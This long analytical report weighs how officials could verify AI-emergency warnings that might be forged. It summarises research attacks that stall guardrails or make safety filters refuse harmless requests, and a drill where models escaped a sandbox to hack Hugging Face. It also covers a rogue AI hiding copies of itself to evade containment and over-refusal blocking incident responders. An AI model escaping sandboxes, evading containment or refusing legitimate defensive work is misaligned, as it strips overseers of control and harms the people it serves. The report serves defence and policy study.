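Voting rules don't account for time. The longer officials check, the worse a real emergency gets and the more likely they are to expose a fake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real emergency is 23% and a mistaken halt costs $30 billion. A real emergency has done $1 billion of harm when the alarm sounds, and the harm doubles every 12 hours until the halt. The chance that a fake survives t hours of scrutiny is e^(−t/6), so 37% of fakes survive six hours and 14% survive twelve.

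If officials halt after t hours unless they have exposed the warning as fake, the expected cost in billions of dollars is

E(t) = 0.23 × 2^(t/12) + 0.77 × 30 × e^(−t/6)

The first term is the harm from a real emergency and the second is the cost of halting for a fake. A halt also costs $30 billion when the emergency is real, but that does not depend on when it happens, so it drops out. The first hour of checking reduces the expected cost of a mistaken halt by about $3.5 billion and adds only $14 million of expected harm. Each later hour exposes fewer fakes and allows more harm, and officials should stop when the two effects balance. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives

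t* = ln[(1 − q)·C·a / (q·H·r)] / (a + r)

where q is the chance that the emergency is real, C the cost of a mistaken halt, H the harm at the start, a the rate at which checks expose fakes (1/6 per hour) and r the growth rate of the harm (ln 2 / 12, or 0.058 per hour). The fraction in the square brackets is about 290 and its logarithm is 5.67. Dividing by 0.224 gives 25 hours. By then a warning that has survived is 95% likely to be real.

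If the harm doubles every 3 hours, r rises to 0.231 and the best time falls to about 11 hours, when officials would be only 64% sure. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the example | Best checking time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 hours | $1.3 billion |
| Harm doubles every 3 hours | 11 hours | $6.6 billion |
| Harm starts at $10 billion | 15 hours | $7.4 billion |
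| Emergency is 64% likely to be real | 17 hours | $2.3 billion |
| Mistaken halt costs $3 billion | 15 hours | $0.7 billion |
| Checks expose fakes half as fast | 35 hours | $3.0 billion |
| Nothing can expose one fake in five | 24 hours | $5.9 billion |

Since q, C and H appear only inside the logarithm, a tenfold error in the starting harm changes the best checking time by only ten hours. The growth rate matters more, and underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it. If officials check for 25 hours because they think the harm doubles every 12 hours, but it actually doubles every 3, the expected cost is about $75 billion. If they check for 11 hours because they think it doubles every 3 hours, but it actually doubles every 12, the expected cost is about $4 billion. Officials who think the two rates are equally likely should check for about 12 hours, close to the best time for the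 faster rate.

Some fakes will survive any amount of checking, such as real misbehaviour that an attacker has provoked without leaving a trace. If one fake in five is like this, such fakes account for $4.6 billion of the expected cost, and checking for longer would only add to the harm.

The answer also assumes that harm grows smoothly. If a real emergency would become unstoppable after six hours and then cost $500 billion, officials should halt just before the six hours are up, even though 37% of fakes would still look genuine then. In this model, an immediate halt makes sense only if the harm starts above about $290 billion or doubles every two and a half minutes. On the same assumptions, 92% of fakes would still look genuine at OpenAI's half-hour limit. A law with one fixed deadline would in effect set t in advance for every emergency.

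The survival curve is the least safe assumption when there is an attacker. A forger who knows which checks come first can prepare for them, so hardly any fakes fail in the early hours. A short delay would then let harm grow while exposing almost no fakes. Officials can counter this by making some early checks hard to predict.

### Deciding as the evidence arrives

In practice the checks return results one at a time, and officials don't have to fix t beforehand. The standard method for such cases is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each result, the investigator multiplies the odds that the emergency is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that result is in a real emergency than in a fake one. The investigator stops checking as soon as the odds cross an upper or lower limit.

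For each of Tern's three sources, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 3 (90% divided by 30%) and a denial divides them by 7 (70% divided by 10%). The odds start at 0.3 to 1, the same 23% as before. Suppose officials halt above 85% and dismiss the warning below 2%. Three confirmations raise the probability to 89%, so officials halt. Two denials lower it to 0.6%, so they dismiss about half of all fakes after two checks. After three checks, they have dismissed 78% of fakes and halted for 73% of real emergencies. They have also halted for just under 3% of fakes and dismissed just under 3% of real emergencies. In the remaining cases, two sources have confirmed the warning and one has denied it, and officials look for a fourth source.

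According to *Asymptotically Optimal Anomaly Detection via Sequential Testing* (2014), Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates, if the investigator knows the probability of each result under each hypothesis. With sources like Tern's, a standard strict enough to make mistaken halts ten times rarer requires only about three more checks in a real emergency.

A developer's monitoring software has a slightly different task, because it watches a system that behaves normally until something changes at an unknown moment. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) surveys methods for this problem and describes the same trade-off, in which a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. One method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when the total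 crosses the threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM minimizes the worst-case average detection delay.

These guarantees also fail if the sources secretly share an origin. If three confirmations would each triple the odds but all come from one forged log, together they should only triple the odds. Officials who think they are independent will multiply the odds by 27.

### Two kinds of sensor

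The American missile-warning system deals with this problem by using sensors that rely on different physics. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). Other things can look like a rocket motor in infrared, but they will not produce a matching radar track. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this practice, called dual phenomenology, as a requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates.

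The system receives many ambiguous signals. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or adjustments in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to a conference with more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which involves the president.

The most serious false alert came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated mass attack entered the live computer system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at other command posts noticed the discrepancy within a minute, and the conference dismissed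 the warning in under six. By then the response had already begun. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, then more, then none, and then a different kind. NORAD constantly sent the command posts test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and a faulty chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause and set off another alert. In later testimony, GAO, the congressional audit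 office, said the chip cost 46 cents and that fixing it and the test procedures cost over $16 million.

In both years the errors arose in the computers that combined and distributed the sensors' data. Having two kinds of sensor would not have helped if officers could see their readings only through NORAD. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to the other command posts, and those separate connections exposed the errors. Sources have to be independent along the whole path from the event to the person deciding. In the Tern case, a carrier's traffic records would not count as a second source if the carrier's report reached officials through the developer.

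The missile-warning record is encouraging, but AI officials would face a harder task. A missile has to burn fuel and cross the sky, whereas much of the evidence of a misbehaving model consists of text and logs, which are easy to forge. The errors of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, and the second was easier to recognize because it made no sense, but a competent forger would supply a coherent story. The missile crews also had thousands of harmless signals to practise on and a rough deadline, since a missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive. Nobody knows how fast harm from an escaped model would grow. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic AI incidents may often be easier to verify than small ones, which would help in a real catastrophe but not against a forger who fakes a smaller incident.

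Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers who handled false data so well could have dealt with a real attack just after it. This worry applies to AI too, because a saboteur could stage an incident to create the same confusion before a real one.

The required standard of proof also depends on what the warning is for. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American military instruction on missile warning. The instruction requires unambiguous warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, but allows more false reports about shorter-range missiles because troops in the field have so little time to react. Hayes considers the repeated requirement for "unambiguous" information unrealistic, since real information is usually degraded. An AI law that allowed a halt only on unambiguous evidence would be unrealistic for the same reason.

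### Authenticating the evidence

After the false alerts, NORAD added software to trace each message through the system and a checksum to detect changes to its contents along the way. A checksum catches accidental changes but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate the correct checksum for a false message. A digital signature is harder to fake because producing one requires a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

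If Tern's developer had signed every log entry and lodged its public key with the incident desk beforehand, the desk could have found within minutes that the forged logs had no valid signature. If each entry also contained a digital fingerprint of the one before, investigators could spot deletions. Lodging the latest fingerprint with an outside body every hour would make it hard for the developer to change old entries unnoticed. But a signature shows only which key signed an entry and that nobody has altered it since. An intruder or a rogue model that controlled the logging machine could make it sign false entries. The forger could also claim that the logs came from a system that did not sign its records, and leaked memos are rarely signed.

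Developers should also be careful with records of drills, because simulating escapes to test their monitoring produces authentic logs of emergencies that never happened, and someone could leak these as real. NORAD had a similar problem in 1979, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD built a separate facility where developers could test software away from the live system. Signing drill records with a different key would be an easy precaution for AI companies.

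Hardware records are the closest thing to a second kind of sensor. Network equipment counts the data passing through it, and power meters show how hard a building's chips are working, both independently of the model's own logs. Some processors can also use a key the manufacturer built in to sign a statement of which software they have loaded. This is called remote attestation, and it can show that a machine is running the approved version of Tern, but not that Tern is behaving well.

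A slow leak would be hard to disprove even with a carrier's records. Sending 500 gigabytes abroad in an hour takes more than a gigabit per second, but the same transfer spread over 30 days needs only about 1.5 megabits per second, roughly as much as a video call.

Outside evaluators can investigate claims that leave no physical trace, such as the claim that Tern deceives its testers. With direct access, they can rerun the tests on an isolated copy, read the original logs and question the engineers. They count as a separate source only if they gather their own evidence, since an evaluator who reads the developer's dashboard is relying on the same log. A clean result may mean little if an attacker has poisoned the model's training data. Developers and governments need to agree on access before an emergency, or negotiations could use up most of the 25 hours.

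### Steps short of a halt

During the 1980 alerts, Strategic Air Command's bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines before anyone had established whether the attack was real. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent because it improved the bombers' chances of escaping an attack, and the crews could switch the engines off again. Even so, new instructions afterwards required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

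A graduated response to an AI warning lets officials act sooner, because a mistaken partial step costs less than a mistaken halt. In the delay calculation, if a mistake costs $3 billion instead of $30 billion, officials can act after 15 hours instead of 25. A partial step that slows the harm also gives them time for further checks. Suppose that throttling Tern makes the harm double every 12 hours instead of every 3. The expected cost falls from $6.6 billion to $1.3 billion, so throttling is worthwhile if it costs less than $5.3 billion. In the Tern story, officials could block large outgoing transfers while the hospitals kept scheduling operations. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking for the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident.

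Partial steps are useful only if officials are willing to reverse them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which act automatically and can be reset quickly, from escalating steps, which officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that lifting them is safe. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as AI agents setting each other off in a spiral, and escalating steps suit an AI that is actively working against its operators. An attacker who fakes evidence of a scheming model therefore invites the response that is harder to reverse. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system if someone compromises them. This makes sense against a rogue AI, but it would let a saboteur cause a halt by attacking the breaker, much as the Triton malware shut down the refinery.

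Gruetzemacher requires extremely high-confidence verification before the most drastic measures, such as cutting off power across critical infrastructure, but concedes that this may take time. Partial steps are meant to help in the meantime.

The main objection to cautious first steps is that they could warn a real adversary. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue AI might prepare for containment by hiding pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles it once restrictions ease. An escaped system may also depend only briefly on computers that officials can identify, and a cautious first step could use up that time. The missile alerts raised a similar concern. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might respond in kind and start a chain reaction.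 An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Even an unlikely reaction of this kind can outweigh the benefit of throttling. Suppose that throttling a real rogue model might provoke it into an escape that costs $500 billion. If there is a 23% chance that the emergency is real, a 5% chance of provoking the escape is enough to cancel the entire $5.3 billion saving. Officials can reduce the danger by first blocking the routes by which a model could copy itself, and only then doing anything else it might notice. The objection is much weaker for faults and stolen credentials, where there is no scheming model to react. If only one real emergency in ten involved a model capable of responding this way, throttling would remain worthwhile unless the chance of provoking such a model exceeded about 46%.

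## Experiments on AI safeguards and an exercise with officials

Fully testing an induced shutdown would require trying to trick a government into switching off its AI, which no government is likely to permit. But researchers have attacked the automated safeguards that decide whether a single request or action may go ahead. The attacker similarly tries, on a much smaller scale, to make a safety mechanism refuse service to people who have done nothing wrong.

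### Stalling the checker

AI agents often work under a guardrail, a second model that reads each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text where an agent would come across it, such as on a web page or in a file in a code repository. The text resembles the guardrail's assessment procedure, so the guardrail works through it and takes far longer to decide. The agent has to wait, even though nothing has made its action look dangerous.

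The team developed the text on one small open model and tested it on eight, including that one and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The text made the models' reasoning 13 to 63 times longer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only one of the eight for which this comparison is given, six earlier methods of making language models waste computation lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for those.

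In one test, an agent attempted ten tasks in a web shop whose pages contained the hidden text. The guardrail took 35 seconds to check each action instead of 1.3. The team then limited each check to 30 seconds. When the guardrail blocked actions it couldn't check in time, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions and finished three tasks, compared with five when there was no attack. When the guardrail allowed those actions, the agent finished six tasks, but on one of them it filled in payment details and placed an order while ten checks timed out. With so few tasks, the drop from five to three could be chance, and the 34 blocked actions are stronger evidence that the attack disrupted the agent.

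OpenAI's half-hour rule works like a guardrail that blocks when its time limit runs out, so an attacker could exploit it by giving the responders too much to check in time. People have an advantage over a guardrail, though, because they may notice that someone is wasting their time.

Stalling one check can also delay others. When several agents shared a guardrail, a single check took over twelve minutes in the worst case, and agents that had never encountered the planted text waited about two minutes for their turn. A government incident desk with one team of analysts would have the same weakness, because a complicated fake warning could delay the review of a genuine one queued behind it.

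Planted text can also persist for a long time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one file in a code repository could raise the time spent on checks during a programming task from about two minutes to almost an hour, and would affect every later agent that read it. In the same tests, planted text led the guardrail to rate harmless actions as high-risk, which it never did without the attack.

### Making a filter reject harmless requests

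An attacker can also try to make a safety filter give a false verdict instead of a slow one. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes so that safety filters would classify them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online, and an AI service blocks the ordinary requests of people who later use them. Four filters that examine images and text together rejected 76 to 86% of realistic requests under the larger of the two limits the team set on alteration.

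The attacker could also choose which category the filter assigned. When the team aimed for "violent crimes", one filter applied that label to about 81% of the harmless pictures. Someone staging an AI incident would want similar control over the apparent type of emergency, because it affects how much officials shut down.

This line of research goes back to 2024, when most work on attacking safety filters aimed to get harmful requests past them. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead tried to make filters block harmless requests. They assumed an attacker who could tamper with the template that a user's software wraps around each request, for example by altering a configuration file. Inserting about 30 characters of text made Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter from Meta, block over 97% of ordinary requests. Success rates were about 20 percentage points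 higher on this third version of the filter than on the first.

Those results relied on access to the filter's weights. Without that access, the attack still blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3 when the text came at the end, but at most 53% on GPT-3.5 and under 16% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also added 20 bad examples to the data used to customise a model. GPT-3.5 then refused 78% of requests that contained a harmless trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. Zhang's team suggested that better reasoning made GPT-4o harder to fool. Two years later, Zhou's team exploited a guardrail's reasoning to attack it.

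Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, attacked systems that answer questions using documents retrieved from a database. They planted one document to make the system refuse a particular question, supposedly because it lacked the information or because an answer would be unsafe. Across six small open models, this blocked between 28 and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. Other questions were unaffected. The researchers point out that a refusal is harder to expose than a wrong answer, because it contains nothing to fact-check and people are used to refusals.

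In the experiments, models with better safety scores also tended to be easier to block. Llama 2 7B ranked as the most trustworthy of three comparable models on one safety benchmark, but it was the most vulnerable to this attack. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that more cautious models are more vulnerable, because the attack exploits caution. An official with a low threshold for ordering a halt is vulnerable for the same reason.

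### Whether one attack fools several checkers

The attacks differ greatly in how well they work on models other than the one they were designed for.

| Experiment | What the attacker plants | Effect on the original target | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short text in each request | Over 97% of requests blocked | 28–66% blocked on three open models, 0.7% on GPT-4o |
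| Shafran and colleagues | One document in a database | 28–73% of chosen questions blocked | 0–13% blocked on larger models |
| Shi and colleagues | Altered photographs | 76–86% of requests blocked | Under 4% blocked |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text on web pages or in files | Reasoning 40–50 times longer | Reasoning 13–63 times longer |

An attack tuned to the quirks of one model rarely works on a model built differently, so two unlike filters would seldom raise the same false alarm. A second filter from the same family adds little protection. The 66% in the table is for Llama Guard 2, a close relative of the filter that the attack was designed for. Engineers face the same common-cause problem with redundant sensors. Zhou's text works on all eight models because they all do thoroughly whatever looks like their assigned task, so buying checkers from several companies would not help much against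 it.

Low transfer can also suit an attacker. Shi and colleagues observe that a competing company would want its altered pictures to disrupt a rival's service without affecting its own filter. A competitor that staged an incident this way would avoid one risk, that the scare will spread to its own product.

These success rates are not estimates of φ, the chance that a staged incident sets off a government's alarm. Each experiment involved one filter or application, and no person had to agree before the system refused service. The attackers could also practise, and Shafran's method tried an average of about 5,000 versions of a planted document before settling on one. An attacker could not test that many forged leaks on a ministry, and each failed attempt would make officials more suspicious of the next leak. The results would apply better to a developer whose automated monitor can halt a model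 by itself, especially if an attacker can get a copy of the monitor to practise on.

### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences that reduced the attack's success but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of truly unsafe requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of ordinary ones. Compressing or blurring the altered photographs was a milder defence but less effective. The best of three such methods lowered the rejection rate from 78% to 61%.

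Shafran and colleagues had more success. Their planted documents read like gibberish, so a standard measure of naturalness clearly separated them from real ones, although an attacker could try to write more naturally. Rephrasing each question before looking up documents cut the attack's success rate to between 2 and 16%. The system also lost its answers to 5 to 14% of questions, but gained answers to a similar share that it had previously failed to answer.

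Retrieving more documents gave surprisingly little protection. When the system retrieved ten documents instead of five, nine of them genuine, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time on one model, down from 66%, and 26% on another, down from 39%. The system did not count its sources as votes, as a k-of-n rule would. Extra evidence is also of limited use to officials if one alarming document can override the rest.

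A common detector of planted instructions gave Zhou's stalling text a score close to zero. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails would do worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. Their results are mixed, however. In the web test, the text slowed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of 7 and the simpler GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28. A guardrail trained to give very short verdicts was more promising. The researchers got long answers from it only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do. A short, fixed list of checks might protect human assessors in a similar way, but a forger would then know what to prepare for.

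Safeguards also deny service when nobody is attacking them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses data from a US student competition in defending computer networks to study how safety training leads models to refuse legitimate defensive work. Such refusals could hamper the people repairing systems during an AI emergency, and they also give deliberate false alarms something to hide among. Text planted in web pages to stop malicious agents stops legitimate ones as well, as Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*

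### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

People would probably have to decide on a large halt, and there is some evidence on how they might reason. RAND ran its "robot insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. They played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts, so the first three runs mostly show how analysts think.

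In the first turn, the organisers told the players that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, with no known motive and no attempt to communicate.

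While the culprit was unknown, the players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and found that each called for a different response. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and thought the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably one that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

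This gives a hostile state another reason to fake an AI emergency. Blaming a machine could hide the state's responsibility, and the target might also turn to that state for help.

The players also suggested steps worth taking whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The last suggestion matters most for induced shutdowns, because if officials would isolate a data centre on suspicion alone, an attacker could get it cut off without convincing anyone that an AI had gone rogue. But the exercise is weak evidence of what officials would do unprompted, because the players were discussing options that the organisers had prepared, and the scenario already had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems.

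Fear of further attacks made the players more willing to act aggressively, even when preventing those attacks would itself be disruptive. A forger could exploit this fear by hinting that a second incident was coming.

In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They preferred to do this selectively, but did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, because it would need to know which systems were in use and work with the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Built-in shutdown switches would help, but two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. In the second turn, players' ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating one infected data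 centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

The players lacked information about every part of the decision rule q > C/L. To estimate q, the probability that an AI emergency is real, they would have needed to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly and tell an accident from an attack. They noted that most of the expertise is in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They asked for estimates of the wider social and economic effects of emergency measures, which are a large part of C. They could not judge L because they could not judge how many further attacks a shutdown would prevent.

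They had no detailed response plan either. One group added that rogue agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications. In that case, an operator who received a stop order could not safely check it by telephone.

RAND designed the exercise to find out what information and plans people would want in such a crisis, not how often they would make mistakes. Its analysts looked for common themes in the discussions and did not report how many players would have ordered a halt. The attack was real within the story, and the organisers confirmed that AI agents were behind it, so players had little reason to ask whether someone had forged the evidence. RAND's list of the capabilities they wanted does not include a way to detect such a forgery.

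A better test of induced shutdowns would give some groups a real AI incident and others a convincing fake, then compare how often and how quickly each set ordered a shutdown. RAND has suggested future runs in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Those runs might at least show whether better evidence makes people more selective about what they shut down.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three later exercises that used the same two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with government backing that criminals were using for large-scale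 cyberattacks. This scenario is closer to a provoked AI incident because people caused the harm, although these criminals had good reason to want the model kept running. The government's backing also makes a halt harder to order, since ministers would be switching off a project they had supported.

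## Fake and real AI alarms, and how long each took to check

The organisers of RAND's exercise eventually told the players who was behind the attack, but in a real incident somebody has to work that out. Several AI alarms since 2023, some fake and some real, are documented well enough to show who checked them and how long it took. Nobody has shown that the people behind the fakes wanted an AI system switched off.

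### Moltbook and the agents that seemed to be plotting

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, screenshots circulated of agents that had founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and asked for channels hidden from people. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes a science website's headline about a threatened "total purge" of humanity, and Elon Musk's view that these were "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared the site to a science-fiction takeoff, a runaway advance in AI. He also shared a post in which an agent seemed to want spaces closed to humans, so technical expertise was little protection against taking such posts seriously.

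Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked up the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising*, Stewart linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Astral Codex Ten also reported that an agent campaigning for encrypted messaging had recommended an app made by its own user.

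A user with something to sell may not have typed the agent's posts. Astral Codex Ten thought the agent might be too loyal to its user, perhaps with some direct steering. Stewart also told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between. MIT Technology Review first said that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared, as quoted in Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), but later softened that wording. It also argued, in a passage reproduced in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), that even the posts bots did write were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up the accounts and supplied the prompts.

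In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz explains that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that opened the whole database. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to distinguish an AI from a person with a script. Wiz could read the agents' login tokens, which would have let it post as any of them, and it altered an existing post. It contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last hole was closed just over three hours later.

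This proved that people could have written any post on Moltbook, but not that they wrote any particular one. It also made the site's records much less useful as evidence, because anyone who had found the key before Wiz could have posted as a well-known agent, and the database would have listed that agent as the author.

### Telling people from agents by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used post timing to estimate which Moltbook agents were acting by themselves and which were prompted by people. The agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person who tells it to post immediately will break that rhythm. Li collected 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. For each agent with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps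 between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested that the agent was acting by itself, and a result above 1 suggested human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between.

Li then found the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral:

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post on it |
|---|---|
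| AI consciousness | Irregular |
| The lobster-themed religion | Irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular |
| Hostility to humans | In between |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |
| Agents talking about "my human" | Too few posts to classify |

The paper concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but these results don't support so strong a claim. Only four of the six accounts had enough posts to classify. If Li had picked four classifiable agents at random, there would still have been a 29% chance that none of them posted regularly. The method did not trace three of the themes to an irregular account, including the two most likely to alarm an official, hostility to humans and secret languages. Li also searched by keyword, and the first post to mention a theme may not be the one that made it famous.

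Li's other main evidence comes from an outage, after which every agent needed a new login. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people came back before unattended agents did. But the outage would also make a perfectly regular agent's timing look irregular. The paper describes a 44-hour outage, although its timestamps put it at about 68 hours. An agent that posted eleven times at four-hour intervals, and once more after a 68-hour gap, would score about 1.9 and look like a person. Li's description of the calculation does not mention excluding the outage. Li acknowledges having no posts of known authorship to test the method on.

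The finding about volume is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li infers that one person ran all four. This is the common-cause problem again, since anyone counting accounts would have seen four sources when there was probably one.

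Stewart's check was the simplest of the four and gave the public the most information about the posts that had frightened people, but none of the checks established how much of the site was genuine. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* accepts that many of the most popular posts were fake, but argues that bots did write much of the rest and that it can be impossible to tell whether a given post is genuine. Moltbook went offline because of its security hole, not because anyone feared an uprising, so its outage was not an induced shutdown.

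### A drone test that never took place

A false alarm can arise without anyone fabricating it. In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. According to the society's summary of the talk, the drone killed the operator for blocking its strikes. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

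The story spread around the world in the first days of June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and on 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The drone was a thought experiment that the Air Force had never tested.

Reporters had good reason to believe the story, because it came from a named officer in a relevant job and a respectable society had published it. The Air Force, like Tern's developer, had an obvious motive to deny it. The matter was settled quickly because the original source withdrew the claim, which someone who had forged the story would not have done.

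An older scare led to false reports of a shutdown. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate with each other, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. Kahn recalls many newspapers reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. The researchers had actually adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the work continued.

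### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's platform. The company caught the intruder with AI-assisted monitoring and used AI to analyse a log of over 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. In this case, safety training hindered people responding to a real AI emergency. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face still did not know whose model had attacked it.

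Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models. It had been running them through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. They found a previously unknown flaw in the store, used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises.

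OpenAI had received warnings well before then. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool noticed suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, another alert led responders to discover that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.
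- On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.
- Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, a third alert finally led to the discovery of what had happened.

The first decision is easy to understand, because a hacking test naturally sets off alarms about hacking. OpenAI mistook a real escape for part of a test, the reverse of NORAD's error in 1979, when a simulated attack looked real. But pausing one internal test would have done OpenAI very little harm, so its halt threshold should have been very low. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

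Once OpenAI took the alarm seriously, it found the connection within about a day. On 20 July, its responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its records. The two companies had collected matching evidence independently, before either knew that the other was investigating the same attack, so a forger would have had to plant it in both places.

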